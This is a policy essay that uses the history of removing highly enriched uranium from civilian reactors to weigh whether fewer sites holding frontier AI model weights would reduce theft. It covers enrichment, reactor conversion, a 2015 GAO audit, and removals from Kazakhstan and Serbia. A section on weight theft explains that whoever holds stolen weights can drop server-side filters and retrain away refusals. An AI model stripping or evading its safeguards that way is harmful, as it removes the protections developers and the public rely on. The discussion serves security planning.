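# Reducing highly enriched uranium sites as a precedent for limiting copies of frontier AI model weights

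## Enriched uranium, model weights and the question of fewer sites

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is uranium in which at least 20 percent of the atoms are the isotope uranium-235. It fuels some research reactors and can also form the core of a nuclear weapon. Since 1978 the United States and its partners have worked to remove it from civilian use. They have converted reactors to less enriched fuel and shipped HEU from the sites that held it, usually back to the country that supplied it. By April 2020, 33 countries and Taiwan had none left, according to *The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

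Thieves would also like to have the weights of frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A developer may keep copies in several data centres, and a theft could happen at any of them. Keeping HEU in fewer places removed some opportunities for theft, and keeping weights in fewer places might do the same. However, uranium and computer files differ in ways that directly affect whether it would.

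### Enrichment and the 20 percent line

Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, as RFE/RL's *What Is Uranium Enrichment?* explains. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. Ordinary power reactors use uranium with less than 5 percent, while weapon-grade uranium has 90 percent or more. Enriched uranium below 20 percent is called low-enriched uranium (LEU), which governments regard as unusable in a weapon without further enrichment.

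The critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, falls steeply as enrichment rises. For a bare sphere of weapon-grade uranium it is about 50 kilograms, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016), a study ordered by the US Congress. That is enough for a gun-type bomb, the simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. An implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze the metal, needs much less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, considers about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb.

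The US Atomic Energy Commission introduced the 20 percent threshold for highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 1954, although critical mass changes smoothly around that level. Fuel with much lower enrichment brings a different danger, because some of the uranium-238 in a running reactor turns into plutonium, which also works in bombs. The National Academies study compares two 40-megawatt reactors. One runs on natural uranium, which is of very little concern as fresh fuel, but it makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least one weapon. The other runs on weapon-grade uranium and makes less than 100 grams of plutonium a year, but it needs about 30 kilograms of fresh HEU annually. Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent comes close to minimising the combined danger.

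Specialists still disagree about whether the 20 percent line is low enough. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Science* that the practical limit for weapons lies below 20 percent. The question is pressing because many proposed small reactors would use fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, found the argument unconvincing and wanted any limit to weigh the risks against the peaceful uses. In January 2025 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of reactor conversion, was finalising plans to commission a National Academies study of the risks, according to *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a post by the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

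Conversion to LEU is mainly a defence against theft by people who cannot enrich uranium themselves. LEU is close to useless to a terrorist group, which has no enrichment plant. But a government with centrifuges could bring 20 percent fuel up to weapon grade in a very short time, even in a small plant, as the National Academies study acknowledges.

### How HEU reached dozens of countries

Research reactors produce neutrons, which scientists use to study materials, test reactor parts and make medical isotopes. Most produce no more than 100 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a typical power reactor. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Research Reactors*, the world's 250 or so research reactors together produce little more than one power reactor. They are most commonly used for training, which is why many are at universities. HEU suits them because it fits a lot of uranium-235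 into a small core, which gives more neutrons where experiments need them. The National Academies study points out that the same concentration of uranium-235 makes HEU attractive for a rudimentary bomb.

Under Atoms for Peace, the programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States first offered other countries research reactors that ran on LEU, the safer fuel. In 1958 it began to export HEU as well, mainly to improve the reactors' performance. The LEU fuels of the 1950s soon reached their limits, and designers who wanted more powerful reactors turned to HEU, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2017). US exports of HEU peaked at nearly three tons a year in the late 1960s.

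The Soviet Union also built reactors abroad in the 1960s and 1970s. Aleksey Lebedev worked for Techsnabexport, the Russian company that handles spent fuel from foreign reactors. He writes in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies* that Moscow decided where to build mainly on political grounds, and that many reactors went to developing countries with unstable governments and economies. He gives the fuel's enrichment as 36 to 90 percent, but according to the National Academies study, the Soviet Union capped exports at 80 percent. Lebedev may be including reactors in the Soviet republics. Uzbekistan's Institute of Nuclear Physics, for example, started its reactor in 1959 on fuel enriched up to 10 percent, then used fuel enriched up to 90 percent after upgrading the reactor from 2 to 10 megawatts.

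Lebedev writes that foreign reactors did not normally send used fuel back, so it piled up in storage on site. Bunn and Harrell (2012) show in *Consolidation*, a Harvard study of nuclear theft, that this fuel can still be enriched enough for a bomb. Take ten atoms of 90 percent enriched uranium, nine of them uranium-235 and one uranium-238. If the reactor splits half of the uranium-235, 4.5 atoms of it remain beside the one atom of uranium-238, so the material is still about 82 percent enriched. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium of roughly 80 percent. Research reactor fuel also comes in small, portable pieces, and its radioactivity soon drops too low to disable a thief during the theft.

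By the end of the 1970s, hundreds of research reactors using HEU had opened in dozens of countries. Bunn and Harrell describe security at these sites, some of them on university campuses, as often minimal, and some had no armed guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, also called many of the sites inadequately secured. Most held small stocks. The worrying exceptions include critical assemblies, reactors that barely sustain a chain reaction and are used to measure nuclear properties or model future reactor cores. Each often holds tens or hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, frequently as metal, and its fuel is barely more radioactive than fresh fuel.

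Attitudes changed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The United States set up its conversion programme in 1978, at first to develop LEU fuel for the foreign reactors it supplied with HEU. After the attacks of September 2001, the emphasis shifted from diversion by governments to theft by terrorists. In 2004 the United States combined conversion and removal in the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI), which it reorganised into the Office of Material Management and Minimization in 2015.

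### What a thief of model weights gets

Training a frontier model means running a huge amount of data through a computer program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. In a study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024) estimated that those of a frontier model take up terabytes of storage. It described them as the product of everything that went into training, including computing power, data and improvements in method. Someone who wants an equivalent model without stealing one has to assemble all of that again.

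A thief who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model over a thousand tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. These figures are old now, but they show how much less it costs to run a model than to train one, since $1 million buys at least 200 billion tokens, or about 150 billion words. Besides computing power, the thief needs only the model's architecture, the design that shows how the weights fit together, and RAND thought that an attacker might infer this from the weights.

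Model weights most resemble HEU when it comes to theft. Obtaining the material is one of the greatest barriers to building a nuclear weapon, and someone who steals HEU avoids the industrial work of enrichment, much as someone who steals weights avoids training the model. In both cases the government or developer has already done the expensive part, and the result is small enough to carry away.

Anyone who steals model weights can also avoid the developer's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs on the developer's servers that screen requests and answers or flag suspicious accounts, and anyone who runs the weights on other machines can leave these programs out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals come from the weights, so whoever holds the weights can alter the refusals with further training. RAND judged abuse "without restrictions or monitoring"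 entirely feasible for an attacker who has the weights. In *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), Wasil, Smith and colleagues made the theft of weights by a foreign actor one of their three scenarios for a national security emergency. They urged the US government to ensure that protections are in place before sufficiently capable systems exist, since a theft could badly weaken the government's ability to respond afterwards.

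None of this applies to open-weight models, which anyone can download. RAND observed that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer has published it.

The comparison has limits even for models whose developers keep the weights private. Stolen uranium is missing from its storeroom, and police can seize it and return it. A thief who takes weights leaves the original in place and can duplicate the stolen copy at almost no cost, so nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy. However, HEU stays usable indefinitely, while a frontier model may be ordinary in a year or two, though it could still do the same harm then if defences have not improved.

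### Copies, sites and quantities

The comparison with uranium depends on distinguishing fewer copies from fewer sites. A copy is one complete, usable set of a model's weights, whether in storage or loaded on a server. A site is a place or computing environment under one set of administrators and defences, and it may hold a single copy or thousands.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 copies of a model's weights spread evenly over ten sites. If it deletes 90 copies from each site, a thief still has ten places to try and needs to succeed at only one. If it instead moves all 1,000 copies into two sites, the thief has only two places to try. The number of copies can still matter, since more servers inside a site can mean more staff with access and more machines to misconfigure.

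A third measure for uranium is the quantity at each site, which matters a good deal when that quantity is small. Bunn and Harrell would give little attention to a site with less than a kilogram of HEU, because nobody can make a bomb from so little, although they allow that thieves might combine material from several sites. Once a site holds well over a bomb's worth, more tons add little to the danger, so Bunn and Harrell consider the number of sites more important than the total stock. For example, in the figures that the National Academies study used, military stocks were 20 times as large as civilian stocks, which came to slightly more than 60 tons, yet the civilian material was often less well protected.

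Model weights have no equivalent of a site that holds half a kilogram of HEU, too little for a bomb. Part of a set of weights is of little use to a thief, and one full copy is all a thief needs. Every site with a copy of a given model is therefore like a storeroom with enough HEU for a bomb, and sites differ in which model they hold and how well their defences work. This both strengthens and weakens the precedent, because even the smallest site is worth closing, but closing most sites achieves less than it seems to if the remaining ones are easy to rob.

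### One nuclear programme and two questions

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including arms races, early attempts to control atomic energy, international agencies and domestic safety rules. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work on it. Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the analogy. She argues that it gives people concepts for describing strategic problems and makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss, and that it is useful to learn which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

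Removing HEU from civilian sites is a much smaller subject than arms control as a whole, and it involves no warhead limits or theory of deterrence. It concerns asking reactor operators and governments to give up a dangerous material they held for ordinary reasons. That makes it a closer match for companies that keep model weights to serve customers. It leaves open whether cutting the number of sites would reduce the risk of theft about as much for weights as for uranium, and what would make the holders agree. The second question is as important as the first because participation in the uranium programmes was voluntary, as Bunn and Harrell stress, and some states largely declined.

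The evidence on uranium comes from programme records and case histories. The records give numbers of reactors and kilograms, but not the number of thefts prevented. The case histories show what governments asked for in return and why some refused. For both uranium and model weights, theft records and risk calculations help show whether having fewer sites reduces the risk of theft. For AI, the evidence also includes the engineering requirements of deployment, which determine how many sites a developer can do without, and the behaviour of companies, customers and governments, which indicates whether any of them would accept the drawbacks.

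## Programme records: reactors converted and uranium removed

The programmes that took highly enriched uranium (HEU) out of civilian use mainly counted the reactors that no longer needed it and the kilograms shipped away. The two totals are linked because a reactor that still runs on HEU soon needs a new supply. In 2012, Bunn and Harrell estimated that research reactors consumed more than 700 kilograms of HEU a year, about twice what the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) was then removing annually.

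### How a reactor changes its fuel

If a reactor core needs 10 kilograms of uranium-235, fuel enriched to 93 percent contains just under 11 kilograms of uranium in total. At 19.75 percent, just inside the limit for LEU, the fuel has to contain about 51 kilograms. Bunn and Harrell likewise say that LEU fuel needs nearly five times as much total uranium. This has to fit into much the same space, so engineers need a denser fuel. Almost all the added uranium is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, and many converted reactors have a slightly lower neutron flux, the stream of neutrons that experiments use.

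The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) has worked on low-enriched uranium (LEU) fuels with the US national laboratories for decades. NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* lists two families of fuel that the agency has already qualified: a uranium-silicon compound, and a zirconium hydride fuel for TRIGA reactors, an American design common at universities. For the most demanding reactors, the agency is working on uranium-molybdenum alloys, which hold more uranium in the same volume.

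To qualify a fuel, developers have to convince a regulator that it will perform acceptably in the reactor. They irradiate samples, measure how the material holds up and submit the results in a formal report. Once the regulator approves, a factory has to make the fuel in quantity, and the reactor's operator has to get it licensed and usually pay for it.

The project to convert the Kyoto University Critical Assembly in Japan began in the late 2000s, and NNSA (2024) attributes its delays to the design, transport and regulatory approval of the new fuel. One of the three cores could use the existing silicon-based fuel and was converted in 2024. The other two needed a uranium-molybdenum fuel that nobody had made before. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes how a South Korean institute turned the alloy into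 powder, and the French manufacturer Framatome CERCA pressed it, sealed it in aluminium and produced hundreds of pieces. The old fuel had left long before, in a shipment that took all the HEU at the assembly, according to NNSA's *45 kilograms of highly enriched uranium safely removed from Japan*. The assembly stopped running in 2021, and in December 2025 it was still waiting for the Japanese regulator's permission to restart.

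Conversion can also cost an operator money for no scientific gain. Bunn and Harrell point out that many critical assemblies run on one load of fuel for life, so converting them means buying fuel their operators would otherwise never need. A few other reactors have to refuel more often on LEU and spend more time shut down.

Medical isotope producers used HEU in targets, small pieces of uranium that are irradiated to make molybdenum-99, which hospitals need for millions of diagnostic scans a year. LEU targets leave more uranium waste, but *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), from the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that every major producer has now converted to them. The industry used 40 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year around 2000 and now uses none, although producers missed the 2015 deadline that governments had backed.

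### How the uranium leaves

A removal starts with an agreement between governments. The 2026 removal from Venezuela was unusually fast. The US energy secretary raised the matter on a visit in February, and American and British experts then worked with Venezuelan scientists and the IAEA to assess the site, a research reactor that had shut down in 1991. According to NNSA (2026), less than six weeks after the first site visit the team had removed 13.5 kilograms of uranium and packed it into a heavy cask made for spent fuel. The team escorted the cask 100 miles by road to a port and loaded it onto a specialised British ship, which reached the United States in early May.

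The cask went to the Savannah River Site, a federal nuclear complex in South Carolina. Technicians there will process the fuel in H-Canyon, a chemical separations plant, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026). NNSA intends to turn the fuel into LEU for new power reactors.

Fresh HEU that comes to the United States goes to the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, and some spent fuel goes to Idaho. After removal, HEU therefore often sits in a better-guarded store, at least for a time. To make it useless for a bomb, a plant downblends it, mixing it with natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium until the share of uranium-235 falls below 20 percent. Bringing a kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium down to 19.75 percent takes about 3.7 kilograms of natural uranium.

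### Programmes since 1978

The 1978 conversion programme, Reduced Enrichment for Research and Test Reactors, was separate from the schemes that handled return shipments. In 1996 the Department of Energy announced that it would take back certain US-supplied fuel. A US–Russian agreement of May 2004 provided for Soviet and Russian fuel to be returned to Russia with American help. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) took over the conversions and the shipments that year, and in 2007 the department added a "gap" programme for material that the American return scheme did not cover. The department pays for returns to the United States from poorer countries and charges rich ones a fee.

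In April 2009 President Obama announced an effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI) converted reactors and removed uranium. A sister programme verified downblending in Russia and improved security at buildings there.

GTRI's successor, the Office of Material Management and Minimization, still handles conversion and removal, along with downblending and the recovery of LEU for new reactors, according to the Department of Energy's 2026 budget request (2025). The office received about $496 million for 2024, and the administration asked for $377 million for 2025, nearly a quarter less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. Savannah River Site's *SRS Supports NNSA in Landmark Venezuelan Fuel Receipt Mission* (2026) calls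 the unit that coordinated the Venezuelan shipment the Office of Nuclear Materials Removal and Minimization.

### The 2015 audit

Most of the published totals come from the agency that did the work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, provided an outside check on the four-year effort in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), the public version of a classified report. It covers April 2009 to December 2013. The Department of Energy met two of its four goals.

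| Activity | Goal | Result | Spending (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU and plutonium removed or disposed of | 1,201 kg | 1,616 kg | $531 million |
| HEU downblended in Russia | 2,700 kg | 4,900 kg | $70 million |
| Buildings with upgraded protection | 43 | 32 | $49 million |
| Foreign reactors converted | 34 | 23 | $5 million |

The spending totals about $656 million. The Department of Defense spent another $256 million on similar work, mainly in Russia, and the agencies together spent more than $1 billion on other activities such as training guards and building training centres.

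Of the 1,616 kilograms, GTRI shipped 1,581 and helped to downblend the rest in Kazakhstan and Argentina. GTRI also reported 1,240 kilograms of HEU downblended in the United Kingdom and 112 kilograms in Japan, but the auditors excluded both amounts. British plants had done nearly all of their downblending in the 1980s and 1990s, before the effort began, and GTRI could not establish that the Japanese downblending fell within the period. GTRI said it had spent nothing on either stock, even to confirm what had happened to it, and its role in disposing of them was unclear. The auditors also left out 22 kilograms removed from sites inside the United States. Including all three amounts would have raised the total to about 2,990 kilograms.

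GAO also lists every shipment. About 80 percent of the material by weight went back to Russia, and about two-thirds of the total was HEU in spent fuel. Less than 36 kilograms was plutonium. A single Polish reactor, Maria, supplied 544 kilograms, more than a third of the total, but Poland still had HEU when the period ended. Austria gave up 1.2 kilograms, which left it with no HEU.

Much of the removed HEU went to Russia, which did not necessarily make it safer. All HEU in countries without nuclear weapons is under international inspection, but most HEU in Russia is not, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2026). The shipments emptied weakly guarded sites, but they also ended international inspection of the fuel for as long as it remained HEU. Whether they reduced the danger depends on how well Russia guarded the sites that received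 the fuel.

GAO's appendix marks only seven of the 23 reactor "conversions" as full conversions, one of them an isotope plant in Indonesia. The other 16 reactors had shut down without converting, as GTRI confirmed. Seven of those 16 were in Russia, where no reactor converted during the period. The shutdowns probably explain why the 23 cost only $5 million in total, while GTRI spent $18 million on just two reactors in the United States that the auditors left out of the count.

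GTRI officials objected to the auditors' way of measuring them, arguing that the programme revises its goals each year because conversions are long projects with technical, political and financial complications. In later budget requests, the programme had lowered its target for total conversions by 2013 from 96 to 88. Annual revisions are reasonable for planning, but meeting goals that can be revised each year is little evidence of progress, so the auditors were right to hold the programme to the figure it originally published.

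Moving HEU into fewer buildings or sites within one country is the closest match to a developer moving model weights into fewer data centres. The Department of Energy set no goals for such moves, so GAO did not assess them. The department had supported two of these projects in Russia, at a cost of $15 million, but finished neither during the effort. Officials told GAO that the Russian sites of most interest were not under consideration.

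Kazakhstan shows that HEU can be secured on a large scale. With American help, it moved 10,000 kilograms from a reactor on the Caspian coast to a secure facility in the north-east of the country, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU* (2019). This is six times the weight the auditors credited to GTRI, but the material never left Kazakhstan, so it does not add to the number of countries cleared.

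### Stocks that nobody had checked

GTRI finished an inventory in 2013 and found more than 13,000 kilograms of US-supplied HEU still abroad, of which about 5,300 kilograms were eligible for return. By May 2015 the programme had not ranked these stocks by how easily someone could steal or use them, and the auditors asked it to do so. An older priority list, from August 2010, put 29 stocks in the most urgent class. GTRI had removed 18 of them by January 2015, and more than 1,000 kilograms remained at the other sites.

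American teams visit foreign sites to check whether the protection of US-supplied material meets IAEA guidelines. The guidelines require the strictest protection, Category I, for a site with at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh HEU, and somewhat weaker protection, Category II, for smaller or more radioactive stocks. GAO found 11 sites that no US team had visited in at least 20 years, four in Category I and seven in Category II. Together they held 2,261 kilograms of fresh HEU and 1,327 kilograms of irradiated HEU. That is more than twice the weight GTRI had removed or disposed of during the whole effort.

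The department replied that it was already scheduling visits and that some governments had delayed or refused access. GAO was unconvinced, because it could not tell whether anyone had asked to visit all 11 sites. Of the 43 sites that teams visited between 2009 and early 2015, 32 met the guidelines on the first visit, a better result than in earlier years. The 11 sites may also have been well protected, but US officials could not have said how they compared.

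Reducing the number of sites requires knowing where they all are, for weights as much as for uranium. A developer that wants to prove it has cut its sites from ten to two first needs a complete list of copies, including those in backups and on test servers. This may be harder than accounting for uranium, because inspectors can weigh the uranium in a storeroom to see whether any is missing, while a forgotten copy of a file leaves the known copies unchanged.

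### Conversions and closures up to 2026

Bunn and Harrell counted 62 HEU-fuelled reactors that had converted to LEU between 1978 and late 2011, and about twice as many, roughly 125, that had shut down without converting. Only 76 of these roughly 187 reactors had converted with help from the US programmes or had been on the programmes' conversion lists when they shut down. The other 110 or so stopped using HEU outside the programmes, and many of them probably closed because they were old or had no work left.

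Only conversions show that an operator can give up HEU and keep working. A closed reactor may still have HEU in its storage pool for years, as one in Venezuela did for 35. Removing model weights from abandoned deployments could likewise quickly reduce the number of sites that hold them, but it would reveal little about whether busy deployments can do without them.

NNSA's official total, which combines conversions and verified shutdowns and includes isotope plants, reached 111 in December 2025. The last two entries are both from the Kyoto assembly. NNSA counted the core that converted in 2024 as number 110 and the other two cores together as number 111.

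In 2011 GTRI planned to raise its total of completed reactors from 76 to 200 by adding 113 research reactors and 11 reactors on Russian icebreakers. By early 2012 its target date was 2025. It completed 35 of the 124 additional reactors. Bunn and Harrell questioned whether some of the reactors belonged on the list, because they were not operating or did not use HEU, but this can explain only part of the shortfall. About two-thirds of the foreign civilian reactors and isotope plants still using HEU in 2014 were in Russia, which cut back its nuclear security work with the United States that December.

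Another part of the shortfall is technical. The reactors that produce the most intense neutron beams cannot run on any LEU fuel that regulators have approved so far. NNSA names eight that are waiting for new fuel:

- in the United States, the reactors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Missouri, the National Bureau of Standards Reactor, the Advanced Test Reactor (with its critical assembly) and the High Flux Isotope Reactor;
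- in Europe, BR2 in Belgium, the High Flux Reactor of the Laue-Langevin Institute in France and FRM II in Germany.

In 2012 GTRI expected uranium-molybdenum fuel to be on the market before 2020. Budget shortfalls had already delayed the fuel by about three years. When NNSA's total stood at 109 facilities, the agency was still running the final tests of the American version of the fuel before applying for approval.

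Until they are converted, these reactors need fresh weapon-grade uranium. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed the export of 144 kilograms of 93 percent enriched HEU for BR2 alone in March 2017. That is more than the 134 kilograms of HEU and plutonium that GTRI removed from the rest of the world in all of 2014.

Expert opinion about what LEU can do has nevertheless changed. According to NTI, experts at a 2006 symposium in Oslo still questioned whether high-performance reactors and large isotope plants could work with LEU at all. By the 2026 meeting, they agreed that new ones could. Existing reactors are harder to convert because the replacement fuel has to fit a core designed around HEU.

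### Counting countries

The programme counts a country as cleared, or "cleaned out", once it has less than a kilogram of HEU left. GTRI had cleared 26 countries and Taiwan by the end of 2013, 11 of the countries during the four-year effort. Uzbekistan was the 28th, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*. The total had reached 33 by 2020. Venezuela, the first country in eight years to give up its last civilian HEU, would make it 34.

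NTI reports that 24 countries still have weapons-usable material. This count includes separated plutonium as well as HEU, so the number with HEU may be a little lower. Bunn and Harrell, also counting both materials, found about 32 countries in 2012. The most recent detailed table of civilian HEU alone, from the James Martin Center, lists 22 holders as of October 2019, including Syria with about a kilogram.

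Venezuela does not appear in that table, either as a holder or as a cleared country. The United States had removed 56 spent fuel assemblies from Venezuela's reactor in 1998 and 1999, and outsiders evidently assumed that no HEU remained. But the United States had taken only American fuel. The remaining HEU had come from the United Kingdom, as IPFM's *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) notes, and it stayed for another 27 years. Specialists who track civilian HEU missed a whole country, so the other counts may have gaps too.

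Clean-outs also differ greatly in how much danger they remove. The 13.5 kilograms of Venezuelan uranium were enriched to just above 20 percent, so they contained only about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235, too little for Category I even as fresh fuel. Bunn and Harrell would give much lower priority to anything enriched below 40 percent. By contrast, France sent back 119 kilograms of fresh HEU in 2012 and 2013 but remains on the list of holders.

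### A small share of the world's HEU

From 1996 to April 2018, NNSA removed or confirmed the disposition of nearly 6,500 kilograms of material, and by May 2026 the total was more than 7,350. The pace has slowed from about 340 kilograms a year during the four-year effort to little more than 100 a year since 2018. Both totals include separated plutonium. They may also include 1,352 kilograms of British and Japanese stocks, which GTRI had claimed under the same wording. If so, those stocks make up nearly a fifth of the May 2026 total.

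The amounts are tiny compared with the world's stock. GAO cites a 2013 estimate of roughly 780,000 kilograms of HEU outside the United States, more than 617,000 of them in Russia. The 6,500 kilograms equal about 0.8 percent of that total, or less if the plutonium is excluded. Even excluding Russia's stock, the share would be only about 4 percent.

The programme never targeted most of the world's HEU. IPFM estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 1,240 tonnes of unirradiated HEU, of which about 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. Countries without nuclear weapons had only about 4 tonnes. The programme's total is larger than that, but the two figures are not strictly comparable, since much of what the programme removed was irradiated and some of it came from nuclear-armed states. Removal has barely changed the total weight of HEU in the world, but it has greatly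 reduced the number of countries and small civilian sites that hold any, and the number of sites matters more for the risk of theft.

NNSA's *Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material Minimization* equates the 6,500 kilograms with about 260 nuclear weapons, dividing the weight by the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms. That figure does not show that the removals prevented even one bomb. The programmes recorded shipments, and those records don't show which of the emptied sites thieves would have targeted or whether they would have succeeded. There is also no comparison group, because officials chose sites partly by risk and partly by who was willing to cooperate.

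The records do establish that particular sites no longer had HEU for anyone to take, and later events sometimes made its removal more valuable than planners could have known. In December 2010 GTRI shipped 25 kilograms of fresh HEU out of Sevastopol, in Crimea, and by March 2012 it had taken nearly 125 kilograms out of Kharkiv. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and attacked Kharkiv in 2022.

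## Case histories: why governments gave uranium up

Ukraine gave up the uranium in Sevastopol and Kharkiv in exchange for reactor fuel, safety equipment and the promise of a new research facility. Kazakhstan had earlier bargained for money and aid, and Serbia for help with its nuclear waste, while Venezuela seems to have asked for very little. What each government wanted, and when it was willing to talk, depended on its circumstances.

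### Kazakhstan, 1994

When the Soviet Union broke up, Kazakhstan inherited about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade highly enriched uranium (HEU) at the Ulba Metallurgy Plant, which had made fuel for Soviet submarines. *Global Cleanout* (Bleek 2004), a Harvard study of five removals, reconstructs the case largely from interviews with officials. The plant had apparently stopped making HEU fuel in the 1980s. It kept the leftover material behind padlocked doors in a cinderblock building with an earth floor, next to a railway loading dock. Iranian nuclear experts had reportedly visited the plant by mid-1992.

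Kazakhstan approached the United States first. In August 1993 an American diplomat's car mechanic told him about the HEU, apparently with the approval of senior Kazakh officials. In October the Kazakh government told the US ambassador that it was worried about guarding the material and asked for help. The US government was busy with North Korea and the nuclear weapons still in Ukraine, and no senior officials took up the matter until January 1994. An American physicist visited the plant in February and reported that the HEU was "protected by a good padlock".

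A team from several US agencies considered doing nothing, improving security at the plant, moving the HEU elsewhere in Kazakhstan, or taking it out of the country. Better security would have worked for a while, but someone would have had to keep paying for it, and nobody could be sure how stable the country would remain. The team decided to take the HEU out of Kazakhstan. Russia might have claimed the material, but its prime minister told Vice President Gore in June 1994 that Russia had no interest in it.

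The two governments still had to agree on a price. The State Department at first refused to pay more than the uranium's market value. The head of Kazakhstan's atomic energy agency asked which market the Americans meant, alluding to the black market. The United States offered $16,000 per kilogram and Kazakhstan asked for about $25,000. These prices valued the whole stock at about $10 million to $15 million. Kazakhstan also received more than $20 million in goods and services, for a total of $30 million to $40 million. The exact figures remain secret at Kazakhstan's request. One American official pointed out that the United States had intended to provide much of the non-cash aid anyway, for example to make Kazakhstan's border forces more mobile, so the uranium cost less than the total suggests.

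The removal, Project Sapphire, took place in October and November 1994. A team of 31 Americans repacked the HEU, working up to 14 hours a day under the cover story that they were preparing Kazakhstan for an international inspection. Military aircraft then flew it to the United States, about 15 months after the conversation with the mechanic. The two governments did not settle the compensation until the following spring, so Kazakhstan handed over the uranium before it knew exactly what it would get. Bleek sees this as evidence of good faith. It also suggests that Kazakhstan, a new state, cared about its relationship with the United States at least as much as about the compensation.

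### Serbia, 2002

The Vinča Institute of Nuclear Sciences, outside Belgrade, had 48 kilograms of uranium enriched to 80 percent in fresh fuel. The main reactor that used it had been idle since 1984. The institute also had a large amount of used fuel in poor condition. International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) officials learned about this in 1995, when Yugoslav scientists came uninvited to a meeting in Germany and described what one official later called a horror story.

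The Clinton administration tried and failed to have the fresh fuel returned to Russia. Some American officials also did not want to give the Yugoslav leader, Slobodan Milošević, anything to bargain with. He lost power in October 2000, and in the spring of 2001 the State Department started planning to remove the fuel as part of a wider offer to the new government.

*Project Vinca* (Bleek 2003) traces the negotiations. The State Department offered $700,000 for the fuel, about $14,500 per kilogram of uranium, which it considered roughly the market value. The fuel was actually worth nothing, because separating the uranium from the aluminium around it was so expensive. The United States paid a Russian institute about $1.3 million to separate and dilute the uranium. In the contract, American officials described the $700,000 as covering packaging and removal, so that other countries would not treat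 it as a going rate.

The money was not enough for the Serbian science minister, Dragan Domazet. The Americans cared about the fresh fuel, but Domazet would not give it up without help with the used fuel, which worried the Serbs more. When talks opened in February 2002, the American negotiators had instructions not to discuss a package deal, and the talks ended after two days without an agreement. Days later Laura Holgate, a vice president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), flew to Belgrade, and the two sides reached an agreement in principle. NTI, which the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had founded the year before, committed $5 million towards cleaning up the site. The IAEA managed the money and added about $2 million of its own.

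NTI, a private foundation, paid for the clean-up at Vinča. The law seems to have been a smaller obstacle to US government funding than officials' reluctance to use the powers they had. The State Department said publicly that the government "lacks the authority to fund this critical element of the project". Officials had told NTI that American money could only go to materials, people or facilities capable of producing weapons, which excluded most of the waste at Vinča, and NTI repeated this explanation years later. But the State Department was running the operation through its Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which can waive any provision of law. Officials involved later told Bleek that the government could have paid, although probably not quickly enough. The fund was small, they were unsure that Congress would consider a clean-up an appropriate use of it, and they did not want the United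 States to seem responsible for Yugoslavia's used fuel. Later in 2002, senior officials assured congressional staff that they had all the authority and money they needed, which astonished Holgate.

The Americans also applied pressure. One participant from another country remembered them implying in July 2002 that other US aid depended on the uranium leaving the following month. As incentives, they promised to organise a donors' conference and arrange visits to the United States for Vinča's scientists. On 22 August, a convoy took the fuel to Belgrade airport for a flight to Russia, with 1,200 armed guards along the route. The effort had taken about 16 months.

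The payments Bleek lists total about $9.5 million, including the money from NTI and the IAEA. The $700,000 for the uranium itself was about 7 percent of that.

Serbia had to wait for much of what it was promised. A year after the shipment, the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of the clean-up money, and the donors' conference had not taken place. American officials had told the institute that its used fuel was not necessarily a high priority, since little of it was HEU. The used fuel eventually left under the Global Threat Reduction Initiative (GTRI), as NTI announced, but GTRI did not exist at the time of the original deal. Domazet had worried about such delays, because Serbia had little left to bargain with once the fresh fuel was gone.

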